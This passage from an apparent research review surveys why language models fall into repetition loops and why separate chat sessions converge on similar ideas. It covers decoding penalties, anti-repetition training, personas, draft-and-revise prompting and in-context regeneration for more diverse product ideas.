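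In one experiment, Yan and colleagues found both the benefit and the harm. They gave the largest LLaMA model multiple-choice questions with up to five solved examples in the prompt. The examples taught the model to answer with a letter from A to D, even when the researchers replaced the questions and options in the examples with random tokens. But when the correct answer in all five examples was D, the model became biased towards D. Compared with no examples, accuracy rose from 52% to 77% on questions whose answer was D and fell from 63% to 58% on the others.

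It is less clear that induction heads start the loop. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theory that runaway repetition occurs when these heads dominate the logits and suppress other heads' contributions. The main alternative explanation is repetition in the training text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the two explanations are connected, because the amount of repetition in the training data affects whether induction heads form and how well they work. It also notes that the causal experiments cover only a few models, which the researchers trained themselves. Other components probably contribute too. *Repetition Neurons* identified neurons that become active during repetition, and their locations partly matched those of the induction heads in one model but not in two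 others.

### Loops in reasoning models

Verbatim loops had become less common as models and training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine such models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any 30-word sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that wrote the chains of thought it learned from, looped in 4%.

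Pipis and colleagues attribute loops to errors in learning, because a student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would not loop seven times as often. They built a small artificial task to show how such errors could cause loops. A network learns to walk through a graph in which five branches leave a central point and only one leads to the goal. At each step in the training examples, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A network that hasn't learned which branch is right spreads the 0.7 evenly, giving each branch 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly. In a real chain of thought, returning to the start would correspond to restating the problem.

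In a variant of the task that is more relevant to narrowing, the training walks took one of the five branches at random and returned to the start after reaching a wrong end point. The trained network gave slightly higher probability to one or two branches, and greedy decoding made it return to them repeatedly. On average, it visited its most-used branch about 12 times, and it reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

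Much of this repetition must come from a standing bias in the network, even though it looks like self-conditioning, where an earlier choice makes the same choice more likely later. The network's second-ranked branch also stayed the same between consecutive visits 60% of the time, and earlier choices can't have reinforced that branch because greedy decoding never picked it. Someone who sees a chat model return to the same idea at turn 12 therefore can't tell from the repetition alone whether the history or a bias of this kind is responsible.

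In this account, self-reinforcement only makes a loop harder to leave once it has begun. When Pipis and colleagues made one training example in a thousand a pure loop, the probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly flat. A very small amount of repetitive training text may be enough to produce the effect.

This also helps explain why larger models copied more strongly in the experiments of Yan and colleagues, yet larger reasoning models looped less. In the copying experiments the researchers supplied the repetitions, whereas a reasoning model has to start repeating itself before there is any repetition to reinforce. Larger models may start less often. In one test, Pipis and colleagues cut off OpenThinker3-1.5B's text just before its final loop, then had both that model and its teacher continue the same text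 five times. The student looped every time and the teacher never did.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found no significant link between model size and looping across a wider range of models. They used 700 problems of kinds that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. Among the reasoning models in one Qwen-based series, the looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, but in the Qwen3 series it stayed near 30% at every size. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, looped in about 5% of cases when reasoning.

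Duan and colleagues also found that repetition of meaning comes before repetition of words, which is more relevant to chat. They grouped the sentences in a chain of thought by the model's internal state as it wrote them. The model began to cycle through the same few groups while its sentences still differed in wording. A detector that monitored these internal states gave warning an average of 36 to 51 sentences before the verbatim loop, depending on the model. It caught 64% to 76% of loops but raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal chains.

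Sampling reduces this kind of circling but does not eliminate it. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured how often, in failed attempts at contest problems, the model kept resuming from a step it had already found to be wrong. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did this in 83% of its failed attempts with greedy decoding and 48% with sampling. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52% and 38%.

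### Penalties on repeated tokens

The cheapest remedy is to lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared, just before the software draws the next one. Let c_v be the number of times token v has appeared. The frequency penalty a and the presence penalty b change its logit to

z′_v = z_v − a · c_v − b · [c_v > 0],

where the bracket is 1 if the token has appeared and 0 if it hasn't. A token with a logit of 5.0 and ten earlier uses drops to 5.0 − 0.3 × 10 = 2.0 under a frequency penalty of 0.3. A presence penalty of 0.3 lowers it to 4.7, and would do the same after one use or a hundred.

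The repetition penalty ρ, a number above 1, rescales the logit of every token that has appeared:

z′_v = z_v / ρ if z_v is positive, and z_v · ρ if it is negative.

As Chen and Wang note, the repetition penalty's strength depends on where zero falls on the model's logit scale. If a used token has a logit of 5 and an unused one has 3, dividing the used token's logit by ρ = 1.25 lowers it to 4, which is still ahead. Adding 10 to both original logits leaves their probabilities unchanged, because only differences between logits matter. But the penalty then lowers the used token from 15 to 12, behind the unused one at 13.

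N-gram blocking forbids repetition outright. If x_1, …, x_t is the text so far, then

P(v) = 0 whenever the sequence x_{t−n+2}, …, x_t, v already occurs in the text.

With n = 3, a model that has once written "effort into insight" can never again write "insight" after "effort into".

Whether a penalty can end a loop depends largely on whether it grows with each repetition. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 90%. Once a single token reaches 90%, the model is certain to choose it because no others are left. In Chen and Wang's tests, it took 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model, for every token in half of the sentences to pass 90%. A presence penalty of 1, which stays the same however often a token repeats, only raises this threshold to 96.1%, and further repetition soon pushes most tokens past that too. In ten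 of the eleven models, this penalty left 77% to 100% of the test passages with no possible exit from the loop. A frequency penalty that counted every earlier use always made an exit possible.

A penalty that grows with each repetition also grows for words the text needs. If "the" has appeared 100 times in a chat, a frequency penalty of 0.3 over the whole history subtracts 30 from its logit, and the model can hardly use it any more. Counting only recent tokens avoids this. *Penalty Decoding* (Zhu, Hao and Wang, 2023) limited the repetition penalty to the last 100 tokens and also discouraged the model from stopping too early. With the older model GPT-2 XL, these changes raised a score for similarity to human text from 81 to 95 out of 100. But once the current reply is a paragraph long, a window of 100 tokens no longer covers the previous reply. The penalty can therefore prevent nearby repetition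 within a reply, but it doesn't stop many replies from opening the same way.

Strong repetition penalties also damage text that ought to repeat. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from one of Google's Gemma 4 models with the penalty set to 1.30. The model wrote "I cannot help with thus" instead of "I cannot help with that", and in a programming task it replaced a command it had already used with one that doesn't exist.

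A more selective method called DRY penalises a token only if it would extend a sequence that has occurred before, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. Chen and Wang found that it still lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. When a user asked for exact repetition, DRY reduced the success rate from above 90% to about 10%.

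### Training against repetition

Training can change the model itself instead of correcting its choices one at a time. Standard training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. Unlikelihood training, which Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced, also lowers the probability of tokens from the earlier text. At each position it minimises

−log P(x_t) − w · Σ log(1 − P(c)),

where x_t is the correct token, the sum runs over the other tokens c that have already appeared, and w sets the weight of the second part. A fuller version also has the model write continuations and penalises the repetition in them.

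Xu and colleagues objected that this penalises necessary repetitions along with useless ones. Their own method, DITTO, targets self-reinforcement directly. They took sentences from the training text, repeated each one until it filled the model's maximum input length of 1,536 tokens, and trained on these artificial texts with the loss

−log( 1 − | p_n(l) − λ · p_{n−1}(l) | ).

The loss is zero when a token's probability is exactly λ times its probability in the previous copy. With λ = 0.5, a token with probability 0.8 in one copy should drop to 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. Half of the training updates used this loss and half used ordinary text, so that the model would still copy names and set phrases.

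The table gives their results for 100-word continuations of Wikipedia articles under greedy decoding. MAUVE measures similarity to human text on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Duplicate sentences | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, basic version | 28.3% | 7.4% | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, fuller version | 7.6% | 0.05% | 0.48 |
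| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – |

The fuller version of unlikelihood training removed the most repetition, but its continuations often had little to do with the opening text. Readers preferred DITTO's continuations to these in 65% of comparisons, and to the standard model's in 84%. When Xu and colleagues ran the repeated-sentence experiment on the retrained models, the sentence's probability still rose with repetition in the model trained with unlikelihood, but fell in the one trained with DITTO. When DITTO's artificial training texts were only 150 tokens long, it worked over short stretches, but the probability of repetition gradually rose again over longer ones. A remedy that works within one reply may therefore fail over a conversation of fifty replies.

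Much of this advantage disappears with sampling. When Xu and colleagues switched from greedy decoding to top-p sampling, the share of repeated four-word sequences in the standard model's text fell from 44.2% to 1.4%, close to the 1.1% in human text. Readers still preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons, a smaller margin than with greedy decoding.

### New words for the same idea

All of these remedies act on tokens, so a model can still repeat an idea by using different ones. Suppose that "sensor" is the token in the worked example, with a logit of 5.0 and ten earlier uses, and that "tracker" has a logit of 2.5 and hasn't appeared yet. The frequency penalty lowers "sensor" to 2.0, so "tracker" overtakes it, and the eleventh product is a yoga mat with a built-in tracker. The vocabulary is more varied, but the product works much like the other ten. N-gram blocking is even easier to satisfy,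 since "turn your effort into real insight" shares no three-word sequence with "turn effort into insight".

A penalty also can't supply an idea that the model doesn't have. Lazaridis and colleagues asked a small Gemma 4 model to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly correct, and every entry from 48 to 88 was Volans, with the numbering intact. They reduced such loops by editing the models' weights, in one case by changing a single neuron. On new prompts and random seeds, loops in four models fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. But when the two larger models had room to write more, many of the remaining failures were long passages in which they went back and forth over a fact they couldn't recall, rephrasing it for thousands of tokens.

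Verbatim loops are uncommon in prose, which makes up most chats. In Chen and Wang's tests, which used the sampling settings that developers recommend, one small model looped in 0% of its responses to requests for prose and another in 7%. For tables, lists and other structured output, the figures were 21% and 16%. The reinforcement of small recurring elements, such as an opening phrase or a layout, seems most likely to carry over to ordinary chat, along with the tendency to repeat ideas before repeating exact wording.

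Even that is an extrapolation, because in all of these experiments the repetition built up within one continuous text. In a chat, the user's messages come between the replies. Unexpected information in those messages can widen the choice of next tokens again, as Yang and colleagues found. But a user who keeps sending "another one, please" adds another repeated sequence to the history.

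## Ten product ideas from one chat

Deng and colleagues studied conversations in which people and chat models each proposed ten fitness products, one after another. Separate GPT-4o sessions produced far more similar ideas than different people did. Within a session, however, GPT-4o came up with new kinds of product as quickly as a person did.

The researchers recruited 121 people online and kept the 99 who spent no more than 10% of the session on other screens, since the others might have had help from a chat model. Each person entered ten ideas, one at a time, and could look back at the earlier ones. The researchers then ran 99 sessions with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o at temperature 1. In each session, they asked the model ten times for one new idea, stated in a single sentence, and each request included all the ideas it had already given in that session. A user who asks for one idea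 at a time in a single chat creates the same conditions.

### Sorting the ideas

Deng and colleagues distrusted embeddings because they respond to wording as well as meaning. Two people advised eating fruit every day, in different words, and their ideas had an embedding similarity of only 0.37. GPT-4o's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and a companion app.

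The researchers therefore sorted every idea along three dimensions:

- Industry context: the part of fitness it serves, such as strength, endurance or recovery (9 categories).
- Psychological need: what the buyer gets from it, such as progress, convenience or company (9 categories).
- Product form: what the thing is, such as a wearable, an app or a piece of furniture (10 categories).

A set of dumbbells for travellers, for example, is classified under strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The smart kettlebell and the smart jump rope would probably share a need and a form and differ only in context, so they count as partly the same idea under this scheme.

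A Claude model proposed the first labels and merged them into 21 themes, which the researchers revised into the final 28 categories. GPT-4o then sorted all the ideas, including its own. When Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the sorting, 77% of its labels matched GPT-4o's. The default model still produced the least varied ideas.

Deng and colleagues compared whole groups by counting the categories that a set of ideas covers (up to 28) and the different combinations of context, need and form (up to 9 × 9 × 10 = 810). To measure diversity within a session, they counted how many categories a person or model had covered after each of the ten ideas and fitted a straight line to these counts. The slope is roughly the number of new categories that each further idea adds, with a maximum of 3, one for each dimension. They interpret a low slope as fixation.

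Their suspicion that embeddings exaggerate the gap between people and GPT-4o was only partly right. They measured the gap in five ways, each time dividing it by the typical variation between random groups of ten participants. The result was 5.0 to 6.8 on the three measures based on categories. It was 16.4 on one embedding measure, which does seem to exaggerate the gap, but only 4.6 on the other.

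### Similar sessions, equal slopes

The 990 ideas from people covered all 28 categories and 208 combinations, while GPT-4o's 990 covered 23 categories and 89 combinations. The gap was there from the start. In random groups of ten, people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average and GPT-4o's covered 8.7.

Deng and colleagues attribute this to what they call knowledge partitioning. A birdwatcher and a software engineer start from different knowledge, whereas every session with a model starts from the same probabilities. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increased the number of combinations only from 89 to 97, and at 2.0 much of the text was too garbled to sort.

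Within a session, the average slope was 1.020 for people and 1.023 for GPT-4o, a difference well within chance. Each of the model's sessions was therefore about as varied as a person's, but different sessions produced many similar ideas, though they matched less completely than the two chats that both run A, B, C.

An older study, *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models* (Nath, Dayan and Stevenson, 2024), had 220 students and eight models list unusual uses for a brick and a paperclip, and counted how often each list jumped to a different category. It also found people and models similar, with no significant difference in the number of jumps. But the models differed from one another, and some were inconsistent, with Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 mostly staying within a few categories for the brick but jumping between many for the paperclip. When the task was to name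 animals, the models jumped much less than people did. These were single lists, not conversations, but the results suggest that one model's slope on one topic may not generalise.

Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro and, in August 2026, with OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-5.6-sol. The first ideas from gpt-5.6-sol were much more alike than GPT-4o's. Across ten sessions, they covered only 4.2 categories, and ten identical ideas would cover 3. The model's slope was 0.992, so it was no better than GPT-4o at reaching new categories within a session. Gemini's first ideas were about as varied as GPT-4o's, but its slope of 0.895 was significantly lower than people's.

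### Does a slope of 1 show fixation?

Because both slopes are far below 3, Deng and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4o both show substantial fixation. But a slope of 3 would require every idea to use only new categories. As in the saturation example, even a source with no memory repeats some categories by chance. If it picked each idea's context, need and form at random, with all categories equally likely, its expected slope would be about 1.75. In practice some categories are more popular than others, which lowers the expected slope further. A person or model could therefore have a slope near 1 even if their early ideas had no influence on later ones.

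First ideas from ten separate sessions are independent draws from the same model, so they can stand in for a condition the study lacks, in which the model gives ten ideas without access to the earlier ones. The table compares them with an estimate for ten ideas from one session, calculated as three categories for the first idea plus nine times the slope of the fitted line. The estimate is probably slightly low, because the line is straight and the curve of new categories flattens.

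| Source | Categories in ten first ideas from separate sessions | Categories in ten ideas from one session (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14.3 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 4.2 | 11.9 |

All three models covered more categories in one chat than in ten fresh ones, and gpt-5.6-sol covered almost three times as many. Over ten turns, the history made the ideas more varied, most likely because the model could avoid ideas already in it. People show the opposite pattern, but their first ideas came from ten different people with different experiences, since one person can't give ten first ideas.

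*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison, though with school mathematics problems. Each of five Qwen3 models wrote five solutions to each problem, either independently or in sequence, with the earlier solutions in the prompt. In every model, the solutions written in sequence varied more in both wording and arithmetic steps. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of arithmetic steps that were distinct rose from 33% to 60%. Accuracy usually fell by a few points at most, but in the 14-billion-parameter model it dropped from 94% to 73%.

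Access to earlier answers doesn't always have this effect. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that on creative tasks, independent answers from the model GPT-OSS-120B varied more in meaning, while answers written in sequence varied more in vocabulary. In that study, writing in sequence worked more like editing, with each step refining the earlier answers. The effect probably depends a great deal on whether the model is asked for a different idea, which makes its earlier answers things to avoid, or for an improvement, which makes them a starting point.

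None of this rules out fixation. A model can avoid the kettlebell it has just proposed and still put a sensor in the next product because the kettlebell had one. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* recounts classic experiments in which designers who first saw an example of a product with obvious flaws tended to build those flaws into their own designs, while a control group that saw no example did not. An equivalent test for models would insert different first ideas into the conversation history and check whether the later ideas resemble them. A simpler check would use the existing sessions. If early ideas constrain later ones, a session's tenth idea should resemble its own first idea more than it resembles the first ideas of other sessions.

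Researchers also use "fixation" to mean a preference for conventional ideas, which doesn't require an earlier idea. Desdevises (2025), in *The paradox of creativity in generative AI*, asked GPT-4o in 12 separate runs how to keep an egg from breaking in a ten-metre fall. About 80% of its ideas involved cushioning the fall, slowing it or protecting the egg, which are three of the ten categories in the standard scoring. A group of 47 people scored 71%, and the difference was not significant. However, the model used these three categories slightly more than the averages from eight earlier studies. A model with this preference would give conventional answers from its first idea, so the result resembles mode collapse more than an effect of early ideas on later ones.

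The slope also can't show whether a session narrowed, because that would require separate scores for its early and late ideas. A flattening count doesn't mean that the later ideas are worse, since a tenth idea can reuse three familiar categories and still be the most original of the ten. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) cites research suggesting that models, like people, tend to produce more novel ideas later in a series.

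### Giving the model a persona

If sessions resemble each other because they all begin from the same probabilities, different instructions should make them more varied. Deng and colleagues gave each of 99 sessions its own persona, a short description of someone whose perspective the model should adopt. One set of personas described fitness entrepreneurs, such as the founders of Peloton and Strava. The other was a random sample from a public collection of more than 200,000 invented people, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist.

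Personas of ordinary people worked better than those of entrepreneurs. With the ordinary personas, GPT-4o's ideas covered 208 combinations, the same number as real people's ideas, compared with 164 for the entrepreneur personas. In groups of ten, first ideas from the ordinary personas covered 14.1 categories, close to the 14.3 for real people's ideas. Deng and colleagues suggest that famous founders appear together in so much text that they lead the model to similar ideas. On this view, a persona's usefulness depends on where it makes the model start, not on how creative the person it describes is. With gpt-5.6-sol, the variety of first ideas didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of persona.

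The description may not need much detail either. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) found in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* that personas increased the variety of words, especially in larger models, but detailed personas added little beyond coarse ones.

Within a session, ordinary personas had the opposite effect. The slope fell from 1.023 to 0.875 in GPT-4o, from 0.992 to 0.816 in gpt-5.6-sol and from 0.895 to 0.680 in Gemini. Deng and colleagues describe this as increased fixation, since the persona stays in the prompt and influences every idea. But the persona is an instruction, not something the model wrote. A model told to act as a student who loves Zumba may suggest dance products ten times because of that description, even if none of its ideas influences the next. The drop in slope is therefore not yet evidence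 of self-conditioning. Measuring how much the earlier ideas add would require a comparison with ten fresh sessions that use the same persona.

### Drafting short titles and revising them

The second remedy is to have the model draft ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from each other, and then expand them into full ideas. Deng and colleagues call this chain-of-thought prompting. They expected it to reduce fixation because short titles leave less text in the history for the model to imitate in later ideas, and the explicit request for differences pushes the model away from its most typical answers. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) had already tested a version of this method on products for college students.

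The table gives the results for GPT-4o and for people. The counts of combinations use 83 participants or sessions per condition, because only 83 people remained in the group that drafted and revised.

| Condition | Combinations in 830 ideas | Slope within a session |
|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 1.020 |
| People, draft and revise | 184 | 1.035 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 1.023 |
| GPT-4o, draft and revise | 152 | 1.354 |
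| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 190 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas, draft and revise | 240 | 1.067 |

Drafting and revising raised GPT-4o's slope with and without personas. Combining drafting and revising with personas produced the most varied pool of ideas, with 22% more combinations than people produced. The same was true of the newer models, whose full pools of up to 990 ideas contained 263 and 274 combinations, compared with 208 for people.

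The best choice therefore depends on who will use the ideas. A company that collects ideas from many sessions would do better to combine drafting and revising with personas, because personas make the ideas differ more between sessions. One person in one chat would do better without a persona, because adding one to drafting and revising lowered the slope from 1.354 to 1.067.

The procedure had no measurable effect on people. They wrote ten short summaries on one page, then saw them again with instructions to make them more distinct and expand them, and their slope barely changed. Deng and colleagues point to psychological research in which people who try not to think of something keep it in mind. The earlier research on examples is consistent with this, since people told not to conform to an example still did. Alternatively, paid survey participants may not have wanted to rewrite ten answers,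 and the instructions allowed them to keep any idea that already felt unique and just add detail. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) presents the contrast as a general difference between models and people, but it relies on this one experiment, and the two papers share an author.

### Why the revision result is hard to interpret

In the default sessions, the model wrote the ideas one at a time, while in the sessions with drafting and revising it wrote all ten in a single reply. The experiment has no condition in which the model lists ten ideas at once without drafting and revising. Part of the rise from 1.023 to 1.354 could therefore come from the list format, since a model may vary its ideas more when it writes ten together than when it answers ten separate requests.

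It is also unclear whether GPT-4o drafted anything. Deng and colleagues told it to return only the ten finished ideas, each in one sentence. GPT-4o doesn't write hidden reasoning before it answers, so if it followed that instruction, it never wrote the short titles and can't have benefited from having less text to imitate. The explicit request for bold and different ideas is a more likely cause of the rise in its slope. Gpt-5.6-sol can draft in its hidden reasoning, and its slope rose somewhat more than GPT-4o's, from 0.992 to 1.410. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasons before answering, and its slope rose slightly less than GPT-4o's, from 0.895 to 1.204.

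Deng and colleagues ran a check with ideas generated one at a time. They asked GPT-4o to revise the whole set of ten ideas from each of its original sessions to be bolder and more different. Without personas, the slope rose only from 1.023 to 1.105, about a quarter of the gain in the main experiment. With personas, it rose from 0.875 to 0.930, which could be chance. The number of combinations in 830 ideas rose from 85 to 103 without personas and from 190 to 203 with them.

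This check is closer to what happens in a chat, where the user has usually read several finished ideas before noticing that they are alike. It suggests that asking for a revision at that point helps much less than asking for variety at the start. The reason could be that finished ideas are hard to move away from, as the theory of fixation predicts. But the larger gain may also have come from writing all ten ideas as a list, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. In the check, the revision came after the tenth idea, so neither version tests an instruction that the model follows during the conversation.

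Other experiments suggest that explicitly asking for different ideas accounts for much of the improvement. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 prompts on five models, each of which wrote single lists of solutions to design problems. Some prompts walked the model through established creativity methods step by step. Two short prompts that asked it to go beyond the obvious or usual categories generally produced more novel ideas, although one of the established methods came close.

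The same kind of request also increases variety when there is no conversation history. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write slogans, short stories and new uses for everyday objects, with a separate request for each idea. In one condition, they added a sentence asking for a response that would stand out from others the same task might produce. This raised the average distance between embeddings by 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the model, and used only about 10% more tokens. No earlier ideas were present, so the gain can't have come from reduced fixation. A steeper slope after a request for different ideas is therefore weak evidence that the request reduced fixation on earlier ones.

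Ibrahim and colleagues obtained a larger gain by planning first. They asked the model for five broad directions for a task in one request, then generated 30 ideas in each direction, again with separate requests. Combined with the sentence asking for difference, this gave the best balance of variety, quality and cost among the methods they tested. Deng and colleagues also recommend generating distinct directions before detailed ideas. In an ordinary chat, a user could ask for five directions and open a new conversation for each. Each conversation's history would then contain no finished ideas from the other directions, though the model would also have no way to avoid repeating them.

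## Asking for a different answer until the ideas run out

Someone who dislikes all ten product ideas can keep asking for another, and at first this works well. Models that give nearly the same answer in every new chat can give answers as varied as a group of people's when a user keeps asking for a different one in the same conversation. Over hundreds of answers, though, they start repeating themselves again, and the reason is less clear.

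### Eight answers to one request

*NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 requests that different people would answer differently, such as naming a capital city in Africa or rolling an imaginary 20-sided die. It counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one answer.

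To apply this rule automatically, they labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The paper gives its accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix. The program compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does. If c_i is the group of the i-th answer, then

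distinct-k = the number of different groups among c_1, …, c_k.

In ten separate chats, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 distinct answers and Claude 3 Opus gave 2.0. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues then took 100 of the requests and compared four ways of getting eight answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro:

- Resampling: the same request in eight separate chats.
- Paraphrasing: a differently worded request each time.
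- System prompt: an instruction, placed before the request, to give each user a novel answer.
- In-context regeneration: a single chat in which the researchers ask for a different answer after each reply and leave all the earlier replies in the history.

Paraphrasing and the system prompt increased variety only slightly. In-context regeneration brought all three models to roughly the variety of the human answers, which came from eight of the researchers responding to every request.

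This method can add a lot of variety to a collapsed model's output. In the earlier example, a model chooses one category 70% of the time and splits the rest equally among nine others. Ten answers from separate chats would cover 3.6 different categories on average, while ten answers from one chat would cover all ten if the model never repeated a category.

The method kept its advantage when quality counted too. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues assumed that after each answer a user asks for another with probability p = 0.8, so that only 21% of users reach the eighth. They scored a series of k answers by

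utility = (1−p)/(1−p^k) · Σ p^(i−1) · new_i · u_i,

where u_i is the quality of answer i from 1 to 10, and new_i is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an old one. With in-context regeneration, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher than the human writers.

The human baseline is easier to match than it sounds, because the models could see all their earlier answers, while the eight people couldn't see each other's. Two of the people named Maryam Mirzakhani as a Fields Medal winner, and two rolled a 20. Avoiding repetition also isn't always right. Eight rolls of a fair 20-sided die all differ only about 20% of the time, so a model that never repeats a number simulates the die poorly.

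The classifier is a more serious weakness. Jain and colleagues asked people to judge 105 pairs of answers, and the classifier's scores correlated with those judgments at 0.60, compared with 0.78 for plain embedding distance. For requests with several correct factual answers, the correlation was only 0.13, though this is based on 15 pairs. The same classifier scored all four methods, so its errors could explain the result only if they favoured in-context regeneration. That might happen if a model told to differ mostly changes its wording.

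### One session or a hundred

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, found the same advantage with a different measure. They asked for products that college students would buy for under $50 and compared pools of 100 ideas by the mean pairwise distance between their embeddings.

| Source of the 100 ideas | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|
| Business students, before chat models were common | 0.773 |
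| GPT-4o, asked for 100 ideas per session | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, asked for one idea per session | 0.452 |

The result can't be due only to GPT-4o avoiding ideas already on its list. The researchers generated 20 lists of 100 ideas and drew the 100 they compared at random from all 20, so about 95% of the pairs came from different sessions. Ideas further down the lists must therefore range more widely than first ideas, which are all a person gets by asking 100 separate chats for one idea each. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, a sample of about 1,200 GPT-4 ideas included a collapsible laundry hamper 30 times and a portable smoothie maker 30 times, and such common ideas often came early in a reply.

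Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed ideas from an earlier contest on reuse and recycling. GPT-4 had either answered the same prompt many times independently, or given one answer at a time while a person asked for a different one. The second method is closer to ordinary chat than a list of 100 ideas is, and it produced ideas that were less similar to each other in all six comparisons. For unmet needs, with no persona, the average similarity was 0.465 with follow-up requests and 0.582 without. Human contributions were far more varied, with an average similarity of 0.254.

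A long list does not guarantee variety. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored only 0.495 with lists of 100, largely because it kept proposing desk organisers.

Newer models still give more varied answers when they can see earlier ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, tested models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. Asking for a list of distinct responses often produced more variety than the earlier methods they tried, including personas. Ibrahim and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between one and three existing answers and asked for a different one. This also produced varied sets of answers, but it required a first round of answers to show the models. Much of the advantage over independent requests disappeared once the researchers counted the tokens for both rounds.

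### Why the request matters

Asking for a different answer counteracts self-reinforcement because it tells the model to avoid every earlier answer. Follow-ups such as "tell me more" or "what about beginners?" don't ask for anything different, so the model continues the pattern of its earlier replies.

*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training experiments on models that write several candidate answers in a row, with the earlier ones visible. The researchers argue that seeing earlier answers lets a model vary its answers but gives it only a weak incentive to do so. When they rewarded such a model with one fixed score for correctness, the variety of its answers stopped growing early in training. Variety grew further only when they rewarded sets of answers with different strengths.

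A model that has collapsed to one answer can recover some variety if it is given an incentive. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) used a simple task with 20 correct paths. Ordinary training on independent attempts made the model converge on a single path. Asking this model to write several paths in sequence, with the earlier ones in its context, restored some of its variety.

Geng and colleagues conclude that independent answers vary only as much as the model's probabilities allow, whereas listing distinct ideas depends on following an instruction. A capable model can therefore list distinct ideas even under greedy decoding, when every new chat would return the same answer. Training can also make a model's answers more alike across conversations while making it better at varying them within one.

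Terwiesch and colleagues asked GPT-4o to improve existing ideas rather than produce new ones. They gave it a pool of 100 and told it twice to make each one bolder. The mean pairwise distance between the revised ideas was 0.575, well below the 0.679 for its ordinary lists. The model changed every idea, but it often made the same change, such as adding a scent to the product.

Even asking for a "different" answer doesn't specify what should change. In the fitness chat, the model can satisfy the request with a new product that still uses a sensor. Jain and colleagues therefore replaced the general request with one suited to the task, such as asking for a different tone, genre or point of view in creative writing. They report that this increased variety only where users want it. The equivalent in the fitness chat would be to ask for "another one, without electronics".

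### Twelve hundred ideas in one session

Even a hundred answers may be too few to exhaust a model's ideas. Three of the researchers on the product study had GPT-4 produce about 1,200 product ideas in one session for *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (January 2024). They asked for 30 at a time and kept every earlier idea in the conversation history. They had to repeat the target market, students, in each request because the ideas in earlier tests had become less and less relevant to it.

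The researchers ran five sessions with a plain request and five with the draft-then-revise procedure, and measured how similar each new idea was to its closest match among the earlier ones. Ideas from the draft-then-revise sessions were less similar, most clearly between the 100th and the 500th idea. By about the 750th, the advantage was negligible. The comparison somewhat favours the procedure, because the researchers discarded the roughly 15% of runs in which GPT-4 rated its drafts bold enough and skipped the revision.

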